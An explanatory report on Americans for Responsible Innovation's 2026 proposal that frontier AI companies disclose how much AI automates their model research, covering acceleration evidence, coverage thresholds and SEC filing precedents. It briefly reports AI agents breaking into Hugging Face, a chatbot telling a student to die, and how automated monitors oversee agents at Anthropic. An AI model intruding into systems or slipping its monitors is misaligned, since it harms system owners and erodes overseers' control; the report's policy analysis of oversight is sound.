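# Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal to make AI companies disclose how AI builds their next models

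## How much of AI development do AI systems do, and what can outsiders see of it?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a US advocacy group that works on AI policy. In October 2026 it released a proposal that would require leading AI companies to tell the US government how much they use AI to develop new models. The proposal follows ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal AI law, which describes such a disclosure program in detail. Both documents respond to the way companies now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and grade results when developing their next models. Outsiders learn about this use mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

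AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments and evaluating models. It ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) planning and running a whole study. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Some companies use the term only for the fully autonomous form of this process. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company had not reached that point. Under the broader definition, the loop is already running, and people disagree about how strong it is.

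Compute is the computing work needed to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model within the company, often before or without releasing it to the public.

### What AI systems do at each step

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It divides the work of building a model between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and collect data. AI took over the engineers' work first. The most detailed public figures for 2026 are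 Anthropic's, and they may not hold for OpenAI or Google.

Ideas remain the step where people contribute most. To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so the results can be used to track progress between models but not to show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

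The shift is much larger in code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A line of a trivial script counts as much toward that percentage as a line of crucial training software. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, calculated that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with him. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, though the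 company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test of running experiments. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test measures how well Claude carries out an experiment but not how well it chooses one.

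A longer trial came closer to a complete research project. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

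Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, and in reinforcement learning, it practices tasks and gets a reward for success. AI systems supply much of the material. Toner and colleagues describe a company employee who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built himself. AI systems also fix technical faults. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the single debugging flag at fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected the work to take two to three days. But according to the website Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training.

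Companies use language models on a very large scale to grade other models. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to grade Claude's coding sessions. Claude marks a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before.

AI systems also do some of the safety checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. When the company looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, it found that the reviewer would have spotted about one in three of them. Human attention is scarce, with about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at Anthropic in August 2026. According to the Chinese news report *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026), about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research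 and development went to safety work during one week in July. The share was about 12% within the portion that AI systems drove. These figures measure the compute used for safety work, and a company could use more without catching more problems.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's overall model research and development. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration, where the model does large chunks under close human direction. Claude's share of work led was under 1% in February, according to 胡's report, and no kind of work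 was fully autonomous by August. Anthropic sorted its research work into types, graded how automated each was and combined the grades, so the 26% does not measure the share of working hours or how much faster research goes.

### Whether the loop speeds up or stalls

Researchers disagree about how much automation speeds up AI development. Toner and colleagues warn that under heavy automation, people could lose the ability to understand and control the research and have less time to react to what it produces. Both dangers grow as development gets faster. Over 1,300 employees of AI companies raised similar concerns in July 2026, when they signed a letter asking the US government to help build ways to pace automated AI development.

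The workshop's participants tended to talk past each other, and the report attributes this to different mental models of how automation would affect AI progress. In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the work, productivity gains climb from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and faster progress overcomes each remaining bottleneck. In a fizzle, automation rises just as steadily, but each advance yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In another model, named after Amdahl's law in computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall speed. For example, if AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and left the other 20% as slow as ever, the whole would go only five times as fast. Progress might also keep requiring new kinds of human work as AI takes over the old ones, which would leave people at the center of even very rapid research.

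The best evidence for a sharp speedup is an assessment METR published on November 5, 2026, based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The size of the speedup is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

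In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasoned that even a doubling would imply something dramatic about the researchers.

- A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that get more out of each unit of compute. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers have to contribute three. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times their old rate.
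- Finding a multiplier takes researchers' labor and also compute, to test the ideas. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery goes with the square root of each. To make discovery two to three times as fast through labor alone, labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
- Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report.

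If better models keep raising that multiple, progress feeds on itself, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The same algebra also supports the skeptics' case, because a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace of progress, and the gain has to keep growing to hold that pace. The outcome depends on whether AI's help grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Experts also disagree about how much a gain in labor speeds up progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats that as about fortyfold and guesses around fivefold instead.

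Compute is the most concrete of the possible limits on acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, labor has to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of software progress. If compute doubles too, labor only has to double. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut this argument, which is about the compute used to test ideas. If he is right, a company that can't get more chips will see much less acceleration from the same AI. Formulas of this kind also favor predictions of fast progress, since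 they let extra labor make up for missing compute without limit.

Experiments also take time. When one result has to inform the design of the next test, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the first test to finish. Anthropic says the trend could also stall because of limits on chip production and electricity, or because good research judgment may not come from more compute and data at all. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has flattened out yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messy ones. That concern applies directly to METR's estimate, which is based largely on tasks with checkable answers.

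An earlier speedup also supports the skeptics. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best benchmark scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged. At the time, Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. METR compares recent progress with a period that starts in March 2024, so the earlier speedup can't explain the later one, but it does show that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress with very little automation.

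Development at Anthropic appears to have sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the cause. It is much less clear whether a second doubling will follow the first, and Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the question in advance. Each side can explain away contrary evidence. Skeptics see a weakness in current models as a lasting bottleneck, while people who expect further acceleration see it as a tooling problem that will soon be fixed.

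### What reaches the public

They still wanted better data, because what exists is, in their words, "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. A company that publishes voluntarily chooses what to measure and when to publish, and can stop at any time. Different companies' figures also aren't comparable, because they have no common method. Even a basic technical trend can stay private for years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't publish the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, until November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve and remarked that labs rarely share such data. A falling loss curve shows that models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from AI.

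Internal deployment hides much of the rest. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, and Toner and colleagues expect them to hold their best models back for longer if research automation becomes a competitive advantage. Outside testers can only measure models that are on the market. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR saw, make that argument hard to defend.

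Published statements can also be firmer than the private evidence behind them. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's published safety framework, which commits it to tests and responses for severe risks, sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

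METR could make that judgment only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

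## What did Americans for Responsible Innovation propose, and to whom would it apply?

ARI wants federal law, not AI companies, to determine what the government learns about AI research automation. It argued for this in its August 2026 blueprint, which lays out a whole system of rules for advanced AI, and in its October 2026 proposal, which focuses on disclosure.

### ARI and its requests in 2026

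ARI is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that began work in 2023. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman and Pentagon official, and its executive director is Eric Gastfriend. According to Longterm Wiki's online reference entry *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, ARI has spent $2.1 million on lobbying and is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby heavily. Longterm Wiki lists Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving as its key funders, and reports that ARI takes no money from for-profit companies or from abroad. Much of the funding comes from donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Unlike the companies behind some rival proposals, ARI has no AI product to protect, but its donors are not neutral about AI's risks.

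In May 2026 ARI asked the White House for pre-release security reviews of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. According to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*, companies would have to pass these reviews to stay eligible for federal contracts, and the reviews would focus on whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons development. ARI spent much of the summer on other campaigns, listed on its *In the News* page. In June it helped organize a letter from over 200 state lawmakers against a draft House bill that would have overridden state AI laws. In July Carson co-led a letter asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

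ARI also objected when the White House decided to share its framework for AI oversight with only a small set of companies. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco wrote for ARI that the decision left open how the government would judge the safety of advanced models.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding, at a minimum, that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine models and AI development whether or not companies agree, and that Congress leave states free to go further. The next day Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, urged Congress to act.

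The coalition did not demand regular reports on AI research automation, and its signatories warned that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short unless Congress paired it with binding standards. ARI's next major proposal was nevertheless about disclosure.

### The October proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation's October proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 26, 2026). DiMolfetta describes it as a framework that would give the federal government more insight into this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. It is a policy proposal, not a bill, so companies would not have to comply unless Congress or an agency adopted it.

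The proposal's underlying text is probably *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, a short policy paper by Iskandar Haykel on an early warning system for faster research automation. Haykel was also the principal author of the August blueprint. The paper's subject fits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Iskandar Haykel* page lists it above the blueprint. This match is an inference because the listing gives only the year 2026.

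Haykel acknowledges that nobody knows how large the effect of automation will be, but he cites recent reports suggesting that it "could significantly compress AI progress". He worries that progress could outpace society's ability to adapt and strain the measures that keep frontier risks in check. An early warning system would be useful even to a government that doubted this would happen, since the system is meant to detect such a change early enough to respond.

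The clearest change from August is that the October proposal, as DiMolfetta presents it, puts disclosure first, while the blueprint makes it one of three parts that ARI calls "inseparable". ARI may see disclosure as the part that officials could adopt soonest. It had not dropped its other demands. On October 19, a week before DiMolfetta's report, its *Statements* page carried objections to how a draft bill from Anthropic handled safety standards, independent checking and state law. The details that follow all come from the August blueprint, and the October proposal may differ on any of them.

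### The August blueprint

ARI released the blueprint on August 10. Rocco's announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, tied it to recent cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which in ARI's view had exposed a gap in federal oversight. Carson compared AI companies to automakers, banks and drug makers, which all work under federal rules. The incidents are good evidence that someone outside the companies should check how they contain their models, including unreleased ones, but weaker evidence for reports on research automation, because an AI agent can break into a computer system without doing any AI research.

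Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* has three parts: standards, assurance and transparency.

**Standards.** Every covered developer would publish a safety framework, and a federal regulator would decide what counts as an adequate one. The framework would have to address five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
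- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states
- autonomy, including loss of control over a model

For each area, the company would explain how it tests for the risk, which results would require it to respond, and when it would notify the government. The regulator would update the minimum standards periodically but could never reduce the public's margin of safety. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

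**Assurance.** Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private auditors could later take over some of the compliance checks if enough good ones exist, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are adequate. ARI models the examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks.

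**Transparency.** Companies would file confidential quarterly disclosures on AI research automation, and material-change disclosures when something shifts between them.

The rules would cover internal deployment as well as public products. Otherwise, a company could use its strongest model for its own research for months before any duty applied. Complying with a federal rule would replace complying with a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

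The whole regime would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review each part before then. Nine years is a long time in this field, given how much Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew within 2026 alone, so the staggered reviews and regular updates to the standards would matter much more than the end date. ARI calls the blueprint, which is not statutory text, a signal of its "legislative intent and aspiration" and says its position on any bill will depend on the wording.

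### Why research automation gets its own disclosures

ARI asks for special reports on only one of the five areas of risk, and it gives three reasons.

**Automation could speed up the other risks.** If AI makes AI research faster, models may get better sooner at hacking or at helping to build weapons. ARI worries that capabilities could then advance faster than the regulator can update its standards. If the government revised its standards every two years and AI progress doubled in speed, models would advance as much between revisions as they used to in four years, and examiners would be testing them against badly outdated rules.

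The companies accept much of this premise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and the company expects it to create problems that existing institutions can't handle. An AI company benefits from looking advanced, so its word isn't conclusive. But ARI could be wrong that full automation is near and still have a good case for disclosure, because partial automation can speed up progress too. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) also treat timing as a separate claim in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which divides the July letter from AI company employees into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the government should build the option to pace it.

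ARI extends the effect to every area of risk, which goes further than the evidence. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic concerns well-defined tasks. Hacking is close to ordinary coding, so it probably benefits from the same gains, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation, as it did in 2024 when reasoning models arrived, and this would leave the standards just as outdated. A government could check whether its rules were keeping up by measuring the models directly, but reports on automation are useful because they might give it notice before the new models exist.

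**Human oversight shrinks as automation grows.** ARI argues that time to set up disclosure is running out as the need for it rises. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's figures for August 2026, which show how little of the work a person could check. The company's agents made over a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 conversation records a week for possible problems. After further automated filtering and an initial review, about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers as top priorities.

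These numbers support ARI, but they cover only one period, so they don't show that oversight is getting worse. They also describe only security monitoring, and engineers check the results of the work they assign as well. Automated monitors may catch things that a tired human reviewer would miss, so the company could catch more mistakes even if people saw a smaller share of the work. How worrying the figures are depends largely on how far an AI monitor should be trusted to watch AI researchers, which is a separate dispute.

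The claim that time is running out is weaker. Disclosure could become harder if nobody at a company understood the research well enough to explain it. But some facts about automated work may be easier to collect later, because AI agents can record each step, which human researchers rarely do. A better reason to start early is that the government needs a baseline. If companies first report when AI already leads most of the research, officials will have nothing to compare those reports with.

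ARI wants the government to be able to see evidence, as it accumulates, of whether the loop of AI building the next AI models is speeding up or stalling. Companies hold that evidence and, ARI points out, have reasons to keep it private.

This is the strongest of ARI's reasons, and the patchy public data and the redactions to METR's assessment support it. The main counterargument is that companies have started to disclose more on their own. 吕 expects Anthropic's figures to put pressure on competitors, since a company that stays silent may seem to be hiding something. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated AI research "intern". It also admitted that the system was weakest at deciding what to work on and often needed human help with tasks longer than four hours.

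But no one can tell which company has automated more by comparing a milestone at OpenAI with a percentage at Anthropic. 吕 notes that Anthropic itself considers the line between AI collaborating on work and AI leading it partly subjective. 吕 thinks comparisons between labs would need a common method and outside verification, and voluntary disclosure is unlikely to produce either soon. This is a good argument for ARI's demand that disclosure be "mandatory and uniform", though uniform data might not settle the dispute about recursive self-improvement.

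### Who would have to file

A company would have to meet both of two conditions to become a covered developer:

- It has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, or has started training one that it intends to reach that amount.
- It has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

At 10^15 useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach the first number, 10^26. Because the condition includes unfinished models, a company could fall under the rules as soon as it began a large enough training run, not just once it released the model.

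ARI refers only to a handful of well-resourced developers and doesn't name them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly qualify. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which also train models on very large clusters of chips, probably would too. A bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, uses the same compute threshold for a different kind of disclosure, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's targets. But according to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, a summary of the bill, a company with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads would also qualify, however little compute it used. ARI's test is narrower because a company has to meet both conditions.

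Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already argued in May for regulating companies rather than individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) explains that a system's abilities come from a combination of the underlying model, the compute it runs on and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A rule for single models could miss a dangerous combination. Regulating companies makes even more sense for research automation, since what matters there is how a whole company works.

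The usual objection to a compute threshold is that it becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with about 10^25, well below the threshold. If automation doubled the rate of improvement, this would take one year. The automation that ARI wants to track would therefore weaken the test for who has to report it.

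The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would subject relatively harmless models to unnecessary regulation.

ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. Under its proposal, the regulator must review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it, and should eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do, with technical help from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The regulator could lower the threshold a long way without covering small companies, because they would still fall below the $100 million spending condition.

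The same condition also limits what a review can fix, because ARI's proposal doesn't include a review of the $100 million figure. A very efficient company that spent $60 million on training would stay outside the rules however low the compute threshold went. A fixed review cycle may also be too slow, since ARI itself warns that automation could outrun the standards. A definition based on capability would solve some of this, but a company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it, whereas it can calculate the compute it plans to use before training starts.

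Neither condition depends on how much AI research a company has automated. A startup could rent a frontier model from a larger company, use it to run nearly all of its research, and not have to report anything to the government. That may be acceptable while the most capable models need enormous training runs, but it becomes a serious gap if automated research lets small companies catch up without spending much. The disclosures are partly meant to reveal whether this is happening.

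## What would a company have to file, and does the model of securities filings fit?

ARI's October proposal would make large AI companies tell the government whether and how much they use "their own technology" to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). PYMNTS and DiMolfetta both describe the subject of the disclosures, but not what the forms would contain or when companies would file them. Those details come from the August blueprint. The two proposals may also differ in scope. The August version covers a developer's research automation no matter who made the AI, while a rule limited to a company's own AI would miss a developer that ran its research on a rival's model.

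### A report every quarter

A covered developer would file the disclosure every quarter, even if nothing had changed. The fixed schedule would let officials distinguish a company with nothing new to report from one that had chosen not to report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint divides the filing into four categories, each covering a broad function in AI development, but names only the one for safety, evaluation and oversight. The other three presumably cover work such as writing training code or running experiments, but Congress would have to define them. For each category, a company would report measures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work. It could add its own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement. It would also report on the state of human review, including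 the share of the AI's autonomous output that a person examines (the review-sampling rate).

A company might report, for instance, that autonomous agents used 40% of the compute in one category and that people examined 2% of what the agents produced. Either number means little in a single filing, but tracking both over several quarters would help officials judge whether human review was keeping up.

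ARI wants Congress to write the broad categories into statute and regulators to set the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. It expects the broad categories to still apply after major changes in how companies develop AI. That seems right, since a statute that listed today's research tasks could become outdated before Congress amended it.

But much of what officials learn would depend on how the subcategories are drawn. Suppose one subcategory combined two kinds of work that used equal amounts of compute, and AI worked autonomously on 90% of one and 10% of the other. The company would report 50%, and officials couldn't tell from that figure that people had left most of one kind of work to AI. Companies would have a reason to lobby for broad subcategories, which reveal less and take less effort to fill in.

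Leaving so much to regulators also takes time. Federal agencies often need a year or more to write a major rule, and ARI doesn't describe an interim form for companies to use. Claude's role at Anthropic grew so much between February and August 2026 that a year's delay could leave the government without much of the baseline it needs. Congress could avoid this by putting a short temporary form in the statute.

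### An extra report within four business days

The second filing, the material-change disclosure, covers changes between quarterly reports. A company that discovered a material shift in its research automation would have four business days to tell the government. Since ARI leaves filing deadlines to rulemaking, regulators could presumably adjust this one later.

The company would report auditable measures of the increase in automation and any responses the increase had triggered under its safety framework. For example, if Anthropic concluded mid-quarter that it had passed its framework's threshold for faster AI progress, it would have to tell the government which of its commitments had taken effect. Officials would then learn about the change in time to check whether the company was following its framework, which connects the disclosures to the rest of the blueprint.

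ARI says a material shift in automation would trigger a report within four days, but it doesn't say how large the shift has to be. It also describes the report's contents in terms of "gains", which may leave a gap. A company might cut human review in half without automating anything further. It would have to include the lower review-sampling rate in its next quarterly disclosure, but whether it also had to report the change within four days would depend on how regulators defined a shift in automation. Given ARI's concern about shrinking oversight, a sharp fall in human review ought to count as one.

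### The securities reports that ARI adapted

ARI adapted the two filings from reports that US public companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. Companies file Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, after each of the first three quarters and cover the full year in an annual report, Form 10-K. A 10-Q contains financial statements, management's account of the results and any important changes in the company's risks. Large companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to file it.

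A company files Form 8-K when an event on the SEC's list occurs, generally within four business days. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require a filing, while others require one only if the company judges them material.

The quarterly and material-change disclosures make up for each other's weaknesses. If an AI developer automated a large part of its research on the first day of a quarter, and regulators copied the SEC's deadline of 40 days after the quarter ends, the government might not find out from the quarterly disclosure for about 130 days. A material-change disclosure could cut that to less than a week, as long as the company recognized the change as material.

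In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. For uncertain events, the US Supreme Court weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude in *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about merger talks. A merger with a one-in-ten chance of happening can be material if it would transform the company, while a near-certain change to a minor product may not be.

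The closest precedent for ARI's material-change disclosure is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which applied the four-day deadline to technical events inside companies. Under the rule, companies report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K and describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same structure for AI.

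The filing period under that rule starts when a company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, and the SEC requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay. ARI's filing period starts at discovery, but that may be about the same point, because a company can't discover a *material* shift without first judging that the shift is material. Unlike the SEC rule, the blueprint doesn't require companies to decide promptly, so a company could study an awkward result for months before any deadline applied.

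| Filing | What triggers it | Deadline | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 10-Q | End of each of the first three quarters | 40 days for large companies | Investors |
| SEC Form 8-K, cyber incidents | The company decides an incident is material | Four business days after the decision | Investors |
| ARI's quarterly disclosure | Every three months | Left to regulators | Federal regulator |
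| ARI's material-change disclosure | The company discovers a material shift in automation | Four business days after discovery | Federal regulator |

Companies' first filings under the cybersecurity rule showed how a vague trigger and a short deadline can lead to overreporting. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new section of Form 8-K to report that state-backed hackers had got into some of its executives' email, but said in the same filing that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Other companies filed similar reports. That May, the SEC official in charge of corporate filings encouraged companies to use a different section for incidents they hadn't judged material, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

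Overreporting would do less harm under ARI's plan than under the SEC's rules. The SEC receives filings from thousands of companies, while ARI's regulator would receive them from only a handful and could read them all even if many were unnecessary. The short deadline is also easier to defend because the reports would be confidential. The SEC lets a company delay a cyber report if the Attorney General finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, an exception that a confidential report to the government wouldn't need.

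### Do companies' filings tell investors much about AI?

In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in their annual reports. By 2025, 72% did. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such warnings match the harms that AI systems cause. It compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. Their classifications closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

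For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next periodic report. In November 2024, for example, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. The risk factors that Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed before and after contained no matching risk. The same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings did include a risk of that type.

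In the same data, companies rarely revised their warnings after an incident. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident. It added that risk by its next periodic report in 99 of those cases, or fewer than one in ten. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all matched incidents.

These results depend partly on how finely one sorts the risks. With seven broad groups instead of the 24 types, the share of incidents that companies never covered falls from 50% to 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts as coverage, the share is still 26%. The test is also generous to companies in one respect, since almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about a company's AI as a whole, from which an investor would learn very little about any particular product.

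A company that gave no warning of a harm didn't necessarily break a rule, since the harm may not have mattered to its investors. The loss of traffic at a few Turkish news sites may matter a great deal to those sites but hardly at all to an investor in Alphabet. The disclosure rates fit this explanation, because companies mostly described risks to themselves. They had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to democratic processes.

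That gap supports ARI's choice to ask for a separate disclosure law. More automated research could be excellent news for an AI company's shareholders but worry a regulator, and a disclosure test based on investors' interests gives the company little reason to report the worrying part. The SEC's system also leaves out many private companies. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse changes in the 2012 JOBS Act that let large private firms avoid public reporting. ARI's test of compute and spending would cover a leading AI developer even if it had never sold shares to the public.

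The low rate of updates is a bigger problem for ARI's proposal, because its material-change disclosure also relies on companies to notice a change and judge its importance. Most of the missing updates concern harms that investors may not care about, so a rule with a different test of importance could do better. But nothing in the SEC's experience suggests that companies will volunteer bad news when they can argue that it isn't important enough to disclose.

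Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule with boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed. ARI's preference for auditable numbers is a sensible defense, because a company can repeat a general warning about AI every quarter without saying anything false, but it can't do the same with an old figure for its compute.

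Some evidence does suggest that AI disclosures inform investors. Another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that share prices moved less after an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already taken the warning into account, or companies that disclose more may have less serious incidents or handle them better.

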